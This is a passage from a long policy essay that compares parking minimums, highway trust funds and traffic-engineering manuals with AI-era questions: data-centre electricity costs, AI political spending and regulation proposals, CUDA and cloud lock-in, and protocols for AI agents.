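It then divides the total among households, businesses and industry. Because the return depends on the value of plants and wires, a utility earns more by building more.

A new customer can lower or raise everyone else's electricity price. Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year and a new data centre would buy another 2 million. The table shows what happens if all customers pay the same average price.

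| | Total cost | Power sold | Average price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1,000 million | 10 million | $100 |
| It costs $80 per megawatt-hour to serve | $1,160 million | 12 million | $97 |
| It costs $160 per megawatt-hour to serve | $1,320 million | 12 million | $110 |
| The utility builds for it, at $200 million a year, and it never comes | $1,200 million | 10 million | $120 |

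If the grid has spare capacity, a data centre helps to pay for existing wires, but if the utility has to buy scarce turbines and build new lines, households pay part of the extra cost. Households do worst if the utility builds and the data centre's owner then backs out of the project.

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative argue in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill* that utilities attract technology companies with special rates and pass the cost of the discounts to the public, a practice they think is common. Many of the contracts are confidential, so consumer advocates can't check whether this is happening. Regulators have traditionally charged all customers for new plants and lines because they assumed everyone benefits, but Martin and Peskoe's report, quoted in Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at 'staggering' cost to consumers*,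 says that data centres "defy this assumption". Parking minimums rested on a similar assumption, that nearly everyone drove.

### What has happened to household bills

Studies of actual prices disagree about whether data centres raise or lower electricity rates. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, conclude that data centres lowered residential rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. Two of the three work at the power industry's research institute. They compare states, and predict where data centres were built using the 1947 map of planned interstates, which Baum-Snow also used to study suburbs. The map helps predict their locations because fibre-optic cables often run beside motorways.

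The size of that fall is doubtful. Watten and colleagues' estimate from 2019–24 alone is about half as large as the one behind the 6 percent, and their simpler comparisons within states and regions show almost no effect. The map also affected more than cables. If motorways spread homes out, as Baum-Snow found, they may have changed how much wire a utility needs per household. Watten and colleagues allow for each state's population and income, but not for how far apart its people live.

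By contrast, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, find that new data centres raised residential rates by 2.1 percent. They link data centres that opened between 2010 and 2024 to the prices of individual utilities. At investor-owned utilities, rates across all customers rose by 5.6 percent, and the increase was smaller where the new demand made better use of existing equipment.

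*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a third estimate, by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, who studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimate that between 2020 and 2025 the data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to residential prices, about 4 percent of the total increase, and $5.40 to industrial prices. They found no clear increase from data centres owned by large technology companies. The increase came from sites whose owners rent space to other businesses.

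On that estimate, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more a month. The garage space in Gabbe and Pierce's study costs a tenant more than eighty times as much. The two studies cover different people and years, but the gap is wide enough to show that data centres burdened non-users much less than parking did up to 2025.

The burden may be growing. Residential electricity prices had roughly kept pace with inflation since 2019, but in 2025 they rose more than twice as fast. Storms, wildfires and ageing equipment explain much of that increase. Data centres have had a clearer effect on wholesale prices, which utilities pay to generators. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses a market model to estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025 and by 15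 percent in Northern Virginia, as reported in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). About half of the extra money goes to generators that would have run anyway.

PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states, also buys promises of future capacity at auction. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026. For the following year it hit a cap of about $334, and without the cap it would have reached nearly $530. PJM had raised its demand forecast by 5.2 gigawatts, almost all for data centres. Customers pay the auction price even if the forecast proves wrong. Rivera Rivota and colleagues also cite a Union of Concerned Scientists analysis that found customers in seven PJM states faced $4.3 billion in charges in 2024 for lines to connect data centres.

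### Making data centres pay for what they order

A large-load tariff is a separate set of prices and conditions for very big customers. Its most important condition is usually a minimum payment, which the customer owes whether or not it uses the power. In the last row of the table, a minimum payment of $200 million a year would keep everyone else's price at $100.

Ohio's regulator approved one of the strictest of these tariffs in July 2025. For up to 12 years, large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request. After the company introduced the tariff, requests from data centres fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had presumably been asking for the same power in several places, or asking before they had a customer. The minimum payment covers AEP Ohio's wires but not the power plants, so it doesn't protect households from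 PJM's auction prices.

Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have also sought minimum bills or long contracts, and Oregon requires utilities to charge data centres a separate rate. In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to supply or buy the new power generation they need and to pay for it even if they don't use it. The pledge has no penalties, so its effect will depend on what each utility and state regulator negotiates.

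Even a strict tariff leaves other customers with some long-term risk. Utilities' plants and lines can last 40 to 50 years. If a utility recovers the cost of a plant evenly over 40 years and the data centre leaves after 12, 70 percent of the cost is still outstanding. Other customers may need the plant by then, but if nobody does, they may still have to pay for it. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring a longer contract or a large exit fee.

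People can see the cost of data centres more easily than the cost of parking. A grocery receipt doesn't list parking, but a rate increase shows up on the monthly power bill, and utilities must justify it to a regulator. Homeowners often wanted parking minimums, whereas about 70 percent of Americans say they oppose a data centre near their home, according to a survey that Watten and colleagues cite. AI companies will therefore find it harder to keep a rule that most voters resent.

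### Could a rule require schools and hospitals to provide for AI?

Fresno's hospitals had to provide parking whether or not their patients drove. The electricity rules above may raise a school's or hospital's power bill, but they don't require it to buy an AI service or accommodate one.

A direct AI equivalent of the parking minimum would be a building code that required computing capacity in every new school, or a licensing rule that required hospitals to run an AI system on every scan. Finding out whether any state or professional body has adopted such a rule would take a survey of AI law as broad as Shill's survey of car law. American hospitals have faced similar pressure to adopt electronic health records. In 2009 Congress offered them money to adopt certified systems, and from 2015 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, cut its payments to hospitals that had not. Courts could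 create a similar duty to use AI without a new statute by treating a doctor's failure to consult an AI system as negligence.

Requiring hospitals to use an AI system might be justified if the system saved lives, but much would depend on how the authorities worded the rule. A parking minimum requires spaces, although a shop needs customers, who could also come by bus. Similarly, a hospital rule that specified an AI product would protect its suppliers even after something better came along, whereas a rule that set a maximum rate of missed cancers would leave room for better methods.

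### The four questions for parking, zoning and power

| | Parking minimums | Zoning | Shared electricity costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Until the council repeals them, and the lots can remain for decades | About 70 percent of Los Angeles properties keep their 1922 designation | Rates change every few years, while plants and lines last 40 to 50 |
| What do others build around it? | Shops and offices set far apart, with customers who expect free parking | Homes that people bought because of what the code kept out | Power plants, lines and the data centres that use them |
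| Who must agree to undo it? | The council, often against neighbours who fear for their kerb | The council, often against homeowners | State regulators for household rates, and federal ones for wholesale markets |
| How fast does the cost of leaving grow? | With each new building | With each home sold on the strength of the code | In steps, as utilities build |

The timing of those steps gives regulators some time to act. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), a study of counties from 2010 to 2024, finds that local generating capacity responds about three years after the first data centre arrives. During that time, a regulator can still require a minimum payment before the utility commits to a plant. After the utility commits, the regulator can change who pays for the plant but can't eliminate the cost.

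## Earmarked money and political coalitions

When a utility builds a power plant for data centres, the utility, its contractors and the town that taxes the plant all gain a reason to keep the rules that fund it. This is policy feedback, the tendency of a government programme to create its own defenders. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two ways this happens. A programme gives people resources and incentives, such as a contract worth lobbying to renew. It also gives them information and cues that shape how they see it, and may persuade them, for instance, that they have already paid for their benefits.

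Feedback can also work against a programme, because voters often want less of something once the government provides more of it. American highway spending built a coalition that has defended it for seventy years. The AI build-out has produced both defenders and opponents, and the opponents did better in the 2026 elections.

### From Futurama to the fuel tax

General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair carried visitors in moving seats above a 35,000-square-foot model of America in 1960, with narration at each seat. The model's motorways crossed the whole country and sorted vehicles by speed. The ride ended at a full-size street crossing of the future, which kept pedestrians apart from traffic and had a General Motors showroom on one corner. *Highways and Horizons*, an essay in Places Journal, sums up the exhibit's message: the federal government would build the roads,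 and General Motors would supply the cars and the way of life.

Norman Bel Geddes, who designed the Futurama exhibit, wrote in a book the next year of a "Federal obligation" to develop the country's transport, and predicted that motorways would help to overcome divisions of class and race. Futurama may have made motorways familiar and desirable, but nobody can say how many votes it changed, and Congress did not pay for them until 17 years after the exhibit.

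The effect of fuel taxes is easier to trace. Oregon introduced the first state gasoline tax in 1919, and within ten years every state had one. Drivers put up with the tax largely because the states spent it on roads. During the Depression some states used the money for other things, and motor clubs and road builders campaigned against this "diversion". In 1934 Congress threatened to withhold up to a third of federal road money from any state that diverted more. Many states then wrote the restriction into their constitutions. Michigan's constitution still reserves at least 90 percent of fuel tax revenue for roads and bridges.

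Road departments had an income that grew with traffic. New roads led to more driving, which brought in more tax revenue for roads. Anyone who wanted public money for buses had to compete with schools and police.

Congress adopted the same method in 1956. A highway bill had failed the year before, partly because truckers, oil companies and tyre makers fought its taxes. Under the new law, revenue from taxes on fuel and heavy vehicles went into a Highway Trust Fund that could pay only for roads. In *The Last Exit*, Davis and Higgins connect the law to a principle Congress had declared in 1951, that people who receive a federal service should pay for it as far as possible.

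The name was the kind of cue Pierson had in mind. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Highway Trust Fund 101* (2026) explains that a federal trust fund is only an account at the Treasury and places no fiduciary duty on the government. But drivers could easily think of the money in it as theirs.

### What a 90 percent match does to a city's choice

The 1956 act paid 90 percent of the cost of an interstate motorway and nothing towards a railway. Suppose a city can build either a motorway or a rail line for $100 million. The motorway is worth $60 million to its residents and the rail line $140 million. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

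| | Worth to the city | Local share of the cost | Gain to the city | Gain counting federal money too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 90 percent federal | 60 | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Rail line, no federal money | 140 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Rail line, two-thirds federal | 140 | 33 | 107 | 40 |

The city does better with the motorway, even though only the rail line is worth more than it costs. Each local dollar pays for ten dollars of motorway construction but only one dollar of rail construction. If both projects cost $100 million, the rail line has to be worth at least $90 million more than the motorway before the city will choose it. Turning down the motorway wouldn't save local drivers any money, because they pay the federal fuel tax either way.

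The bias was often stronger in practice, because the state usually paid the remaining 10 percent and the city got its motorway almost free. The match helps explain why so few cities built rail lines to replace their streetcars, but it can't explain why the streetcars closed, since most had gone by 1956.

The last row shows the terms Congress offered from 1964, when it began to pay up to two-thirds of the cost of transit projects. At that rate the rail line is easily the better choice. But Congress authorised only $375 million for the first three years, from general revenue, whereas the 1956 act had authorised $25 billion for the interstates. After 1964 the small budget held transit back more than the matching rate did.

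### How the fund outlived its principle

In 1982, urban and rural members of Congress struck a bargain that gave transit a permanent share of the fund. The fuel tax rose from 4 cents a gallon to 9, and one of the five new cents went to a Mass Transit Account. All of the original 4 cents and all the taxes on trucks still go to highways. Public transport therefore received an average of 12.3 percent of the fund's tax revenue between 2015 and 2024, although Congress lets it spend more, about 18 percent of the total. The bargain also gave transit agencies, which might otherwise have opposed the fund, a reason to defend it.

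The coalition has protected the spending much better than the tax. Congress last raised the federal fuel tax in 1993, and the fund ran short in 2008. Since then Congress has transferred $275.5 billion into it, mostly from general revenue. The Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031* (2026) puts the fund's 2025 receipts at $44.2 billion, not counting interest, and its spending at $74.8 billion, so taxes covered about 59 percent of spending. The House's current highway bill would need another $150 billion in transfers by 2031.

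Transportation for America's *The Highway Trust Fund isn't on life support* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the fund's spending since 2008 has come from general taxes and other sources besides road users. The group campaigns to change how the money is spent, but the figure comes from the Congressional Research Service. The fund began as a way to make drivers pay for their own roads, but people without cars now pay too, much as they do under parking minimums.

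Earmarked money proved safer than other transport money in the autumn of 2026, when Congress extended the transport programmes until 11 December. The trust fund's programmes, for transit as well as roads, continued at the previous year's level, but the extra money that Congress had promised in 2021 from outside the fund lapsed. *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), a bulletin from the transit industry association APTA, reports that this cut federal money for public transport by 20 percent and for passenger rail by 81 percent.

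Earmarks have limits, though. In July the federal transport department proposed that Congress abolish the Mass Transit Account and give the whole fuel tax to the highway fund (Devitt, 2026, *Trump administration pushes for more private activity bonds*).

### Do AI firms shape the rules?

People who expect AI firms to build a similar coalition often treat three separate claims as one: that the firms shape the rules, that the rules favour established firms, and that the rules then create groups that defend them. Any one of these can be true without the others. The Highway Trust Fund, for example, had powerful defenders, but it favoured cars in general and did not help Studebaker compete with Chevrolet.

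AI companies and their investors are trying to shape the rules, most visibly through super PACs, campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws (pre-emption). Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

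Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $50.7 million in spending by the networks on the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First, which supported Bores, outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him, by nearly two to one, but he lost. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without gaining an ally in Congress.

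In November it lost all three competitive races it entered, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). One was a Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Gage also finds that groups favouring tighter rules spent $44.4 million over the cycle, against $27.9 million from those favouring lighter ones. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Public First's Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that a candidate's party mattered far more than the money. Even so, nothing in the results would deter a legislator from regulating AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

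Attempts to override state AI laws have also had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration found too burdensome. Congress used the same kind of threat in 1934 to keep states from spending fuel taxes on anything but roads.

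A bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would also pre-empt some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to pass a stricter law that requires testing of the most powerful models and pre-empts state law more narrowly. Companies would then get national rules, but not the light ones that Leading the Future spent money to secure.

Voluntary rules may give the firms more influence. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards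 for their internal controls are due a month later.

This is the closest AI has come to the model traffic ordinance that car interests wrote and the Commerce Department issued in the 1920s. If Congress or a state later wants a standard for AI auditing, it will find one ready to copy. If the six companies write most of that standard, their current practices could become the legal minimum for every firm, including those that work quite differently.

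### Do the rules favour the leaders?

The dispute over this turns largely on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Amodei also warned that a commercial race can make the risks worse. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

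- Developers assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders test and audit them.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
- A speed limit applies to AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to make the next one.
- Developers pace the advance of the strongest models.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Leading the Future's supporters similarly argue that regulation entrenches incumbents, and add that it helps China.

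Writers on the left also object to letting Anthropic lead, but they worry that the rules will be too weak. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning it. Karpf (2026) adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei is "very concerned" but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside monitors to bank regulators, arguing that banks obey their regulators because the government can punish them.

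Anthropic's defence is that the rules it asks for would bind Anthropic itself. Amodei acknowledges the accusation of capture and says the company has pressed for regulation despite it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic and other safety advocates at first backed modest measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, because nobody yet knew what stronger rules should look like. The November proposals also partly address Karpf's point about penalties, since they would be law and the government could block a risky training run.

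The other firms' behaviour doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory capture. If safety rules plainly protected the leading labs, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund the campaign against those rules. Altman responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown, so OpenAI's two most senior people have backed different sides. Andreessen and Horowitz have their own interests, because their firm invests in start-ups.

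The critics have a stronger case about cost. Suppose audits and evaluations cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A revenue threshold can prevent this by keeping the start-up's costs low until it is large enough to afford them. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for instance, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

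The effect of a waiting period also depends on its wording. If it applied only to models stronger than any existing one, it would hold back the leader and give rivals time to catch up. If it applied whenever a company's new model was much stronger than its last, it would also slow the rivals, and the leader would stay ahead. The public might be safer under either version. Legislators will learn more about whom a rule protects by working through cases like these than by trying to judge Amodei's sincerity.

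### Who would defend the rules?

No AI law is old enough to show whether it will create its own defenders as the highway fund did, but some investors and local governments already depend on the build-out of data centres. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply after the November elections because investors feared that Democrats would slow this construction. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, gets a large part of its tax revenue from them and would have to raise other taxes or cut services if they left.

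Elsewhere the build-out has mostly created opposition. In November, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with the industry winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. These places don't represent the whole country, because disputes there had already reached the ballot, but one win in 41 is hard to attribute to chance. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity.

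AI's effect on the other races is less clear. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology, but Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The poll doesn't settle the disagreement, because voters who called AI a major factor might have voted the same way without it.

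Highways also met opposition, but most of the revolts against urban motorways came after funding had begun, when millions of people already drove on the finished sections every day. Few people who live near a data centre use it, and opponents have organised while much of the planned capacity is still unbuilt. Policy feedback has so far worked against the AI firms in the places where they build, and there is no sign yet of a popular coalition like the one that supported the roads.

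### The four questions for trust funds and AI laws

The Highway Trust Fund has lasted 70 years, even though its own taxes stopped covering its costs 18 years ago. A federal AI law would likewise stay in force until Congress changed it. The White House Accord is much more fragile, since a company or a new president could drop it.

State road departments, contractors and, since 1982, transit agencies plan their work around the fund. A law that required audits and resident evaluators would create a similar but smaller group of auditing firms, evaluators and the companies' compliance staff. They might defend the law because it keeps people safe, but they would also have jobs to protect.

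Changing either one takes both houses of Congress and the president, and in practice 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim thought the Democrats might reach 56 seats, in what was by some measures their best result since Watergate, and they would still need four Republicans. The 60-vote requirement makes a strong AI law hard to pass and would make a weak one just as hard to fix. Pre-emption makes changes harder still, because a state can amend its own AI law alone but would have to persuade Congress to change a federal law that overrides it.

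Leaving the highway fund has become harder with each road that a state must maintain and each group that Congress has added to the beneficiaries. An AI law would probably be easy to abandon at first and become harder to abandon as companies built their testing around the required procedures. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the law, but the highway programmes expire every few years and Congress keeps renewing them. The latest extension passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, in a bill that also kept the rest of the government open.

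## Technical standards and compatibility

A technical standard can settle a choice for decades without a vote in any legislature. The term covers three different things:

- A design standard fixes how someone must build a thing, such as the width of a traffic lane.
- An interface standard fixes how separately made things connect, as a railway gauge does. Each maker can still change everything else.
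- A proprietary interface belongs to one company and becomes a standard because so many people build on it. The main example in AI is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

The history of American road manuals, which are design standards, shows how advice can come to work almost like law. Most current disputes about AI standards instead concern interfaces, which carry different risks.

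### How engineers set a speed limit

Two manuals shape most American streets. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* covers signs, signals, markings and the method for changing speed limits. It dates from 1935, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has run it since 1971 (Bronin and Shill, 2021, *Rewriting Our Nation's Deadly Traffic Manual*). The Green Book, from the association of state highway officials (AASHTO), covers the shape of the road, including lanes and curves.

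For decades the traffic manual encouraged engineers to set limits by the 85th-percentile method. TxDOT's *Determining the 85th Percentile Speed*, the Texas transport department's guide, gives the steps:

1. On an ordinary weekday, outside the rush hour and in good weather, measure the speed of at least 125 cars in each direction.
2. Count only cars whose drivers are choosing their own speed. In a line of traffic, that means only the first car.
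3. Put the speeds in order and find the car 85 percent of the way up from the slowest. Out of 125 cars, it is the 106th.
4. Set the limit as near as possible to that car's speed, which is 48 miles an hour in the Texas example.

The theory behind the 85th percentile rule is that most drivers are sensible and don't want to crash, so a limit well below their usual speed would punish reasonable people. Engineers also believed that the rule prevented crashes by making speeds more uniform (Murphy, 2025, *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule*). But the sample includes only drivers, at the times of day when they can go fastest, so people waiting to cross the road have no effect on the result.

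The method can also push limits upwards. In an example from Shill, a street has a limit of 30 mph and an 85th-percentile speed of 40, so the city raises the limit to 40. Drivers then speed up to 45, which justifies another increase. If they keep adding 0.5 mph for every 1 mph the limit rises, the limit approaches 50, instead of staying at 40 as it would if they ignored the signs.

The evidence for the method was always thin. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed is the safest on all types of road. A Californian official quoted by Shill traced the method to a single 1960 study of only rural roads.

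The traffic manual's rules on crossings had a similar bias. An engineer could justify a mid-block pedestrian signal on a major street by counting at least 107 people an hour crossing there, or by documenting at least five serious crashes within twelve months. Few people walk across a road that frightens them, so the count may be low because the road needs a signal.

### Grades for traffic and widths for lanes

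Engineers also grade roads from A to F by how well traffic flows, a system called level of service. At traffic lights, an A means drivers wait ten seconds or less on average, and an F means more than 80 seconds. Many cities required developers of new buildings to keep nearby junctions above a certain grade. In a case study of California, the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) describes how developers met such requirements by widening roads and narrowing pavements.

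The grades also favoured building on the edge of town. A block of flats near a station adds cars to a junction that is already busy, while houses in open country add them to empty roads, even if the residents drive much further. Since July 2020, California's environmental reviews have measured how much driving a project causes instead of how long it delays drivers.

Lane widths show how a flexible guide can become a rigid rule. FHWA's *Lane Width* lists the Green Book's widths as 12 feet for motorways, 10 to 12 for main urban roads and 9 to 12 for local streets. Yet by 2010, 24 states had set a minimum of 11 feet and six more had set a minimum of 12, according to *Narrow lanes are safer, but they can be extremely difficult to build* (McCahill, 2024).

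McCahill describes a Johns Hopkins study of more than 1,100 stretches of road in seven cities. Nine-foot lanes were as safe as 10- or 11-foot lanes and safer than 12-foot lanes, most clearly at 30 to 35 miles an hour. But a review from Iowa State University (2024) cites research in New Jersey in which widening urban lanes to 12 feet cut crashes by about a fifth. On rural two-lane roads, 9-foot lanes had between 5 and 50 percent more crashes than 12-foot lanes. Fast rural roads probably need wider lanes, but the evidence on city streets is mixed. These findings reasonably support the Green Book's ranges but give little support for a single state minimum.

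Even where standards allow narrower lanes, cities may not build them. Vermont allows 9-foot lanes, but the Johns Hopkins researchers found that nobody had built any. Officials there worried mainly about lawsuits, but also about clearing snow. Fire codes require access roads at least 20 feet wide, and bus operators want lanes of 11 feet or more, so an engineer who wants a narrower street has to persuade several other departments.

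### Why engineers treat advice as law

Each state must adopt the federal traffic manual, or something close to it, within two years of a new edition. A state that doesn't comply can lose federal road money. The National Academies' *Addressing Liability Issues of Proactive Safety Improvements* (2026) counts 18 states that use the manual unchanged, 22 that add a supplement and 10 that write their own version.

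Liability gives engineers a reason to follow design manuals closely. Georgia's law protects the state from claims over a road design that substantially followed generally accepted standards at the time. After a fatal crash at a junction there, the victim's family argued that the junction needed more signs. The manual said that engineers "may" put signs in the central strip, and the court dismissed the case. Kansas has a similar law. An engineer who designs a standard street therefore has a legal defence, while one who tries a safer but unusual design may have to justify it in court.

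Much of this advice was never compulsory. Shill writes that the FHWA has called it a "myth" that engineers must use the 85th-percentile method. eCFR's *Design Standards for Highways* makes the Green Book binding only on the National Highway System, though it applies there no matter who pays. This federal regulation specifies the 2018 edition, so a state that wants to use a later one there needs federal approval until the government amends the rule.

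State officials and traffic engineers wrote the manuals, and legislators and courts gave people reasons to follow them, so none of this required a car company. Motordom had helped establish the idea that streets were for traffic, but by the time the manuals matured, it no longer needed to defend that idea street by street.

When the FHWA proposed a new edition of the traffic manual in 2020, it received over 26,500 comments. Bronin and Shill expected the core to survive for years anyway. They were partly wrong. The edition of December 2023, the first since 2009, tells engineers not to use the 85th-percentile speed on main roads in towns and suburbs without considering other evidence. ITE's *Setting Speed Limits*, from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, lists six factors in the current version, which dates from December 2025:

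- what stands beside the road and who uses it
- the road's design
- whether the area is rural, suburban or urban
- crashes over at least a year
- the range of speeds
- how speeds have changed

The old advice to set the limit within five miles an hour of the 85th percentile speed now covers only motorways and rural highways, and only after engineers have considered all other factors. Practice may change more slowly than the advice. The Texas guide still bases limits "primarily" on the 85th percentile, and advocates quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Feds, Advocates Talk About What's in the New MUTCD and What Isn't* (2023) feared that many engineers would not use their new freedom. Wide lanes and long views also still encourage people to drive fast after a city lowers the limit.

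### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Nvidia's chips perform thousands of small calculations at once. Nvidia first sold them for computer graphics, and in 2007 it released CUDA so that programmers could use them for other work. CUDA includes a programming language based on C++, tools that turn code into chip instructions, and many ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices. It is free, but Nvidia supports it only on its own chips.

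Switching away from Nvidia's chips is harder the more directly a programmer's code controls them. Researchers who use PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building AI models, can often run much the same code on chips from AMD or Google, because PyTorch calls the right routines for each. A company that has written its own kernels, small programs that run directly on the chip, has to convert them. AMD's programming language, HIP, copies most of CUDA's commands, and AMD's tools do much of the conversion.

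Making the converted code fast is harder. Nvidia's chips process threads of work in groups of 32, while AMD's main data centre chips use groups of 64, and the two arrange their memory differently. A program tuned for one may give the right answers on the other but take much longer. If it runs 20 percent slower, the rival chip has to cost 20 percent less per hour to break even.

Large companies can absorb these costs more easily. Suppose it costs $2 million to convert a developer's software, and the rival's chips then save 10 percent of its computing bill. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing would recover the cost in about a week, while a university laboratory that spends $1 million a year would need 20 years. Consistent with this, Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic spreads its work across chips from several designers. CUDA locks in smaller customers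 the most, because they cannot afford to switch.

AI could change that calculation. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes AI agents that plan a programming task, write the code, test it and revise it in a loop. This method suits kernel conversion because agents can check the new program against the old one. Given the same inputs, both should produce the same outputs, apart from small rounding differences. If agents cut the cost of conversion to $50,000, the university would recover it in six months. Agents can also write new CUDA code, and they have plenty of examples to learn from, so Nvidia benefits too.

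Schieferdecker also argues that control over the tools for making software becomes more important as AI does more of that work. A company might use an AI model to stop depending on its chip supplier and end up depending on the model's supplier instead.

### Why so few customers change clouds

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent nearly two years investigating cloud computing. CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that competition is "not working well". Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power, and fewer than 1 percent of customers change provider each year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*. A low rate of switching could simply mean that customers are satisfied, so the CMA's findings about what stops them carry more weight:

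- Incompatible services. A database on one cloud may have no exact equivalent on another, so the customer has to rewrite the software that uses it.
- Transfer fees. Providers charge customers to move data out, which the industry calls egress.
- Licences. Microsoft's terms make some of its software more expensive to run on rivals' clouds.

The law firm Mills & Reeve adds committed-spend agreements, in which a customer promises to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* does not list these among the limits on choice. They are harder to judge because customers get lower prices, but leaving one early can cost far more than the transfer fees. At five cents a gigabyte, a company would pay $50,000 to move a million gigabytes. If it had promised to spend $10 million over three years and had spent only $6 million, it could still owe the other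 $4 million.

*Cloud services market investigation*, by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), recommended that the authority use newer powers to consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to set rules for each company. The inquiry itself imposed no remedies. The CMA has since accepted voluntary commitments, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, but it can still pursue strategic market status later.

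The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets customers leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. It may charge no more than the move costs it until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. Providers of basic computing must help customers get equivalent results on the new cloud, and providers of more specialised services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a usable format.

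The ban on fees will probably matter less than the rules on interfaces. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already agreed in 2024 to waive transfer fees for customers who left completely. The Data Act also lets providers charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the company in the example might still owe part of its $4 million. Customers who export their data may also have to rewrite the software that uses it. A business may therefore choose whichever AI model its cloud provider offers, because its data is already there.

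### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using other software, such as a calendar or a company database. Without a common interface, developers need a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools would take 1,000 connectors. If they all used the same protocol, each application and tool would need only one, for a total of 110.

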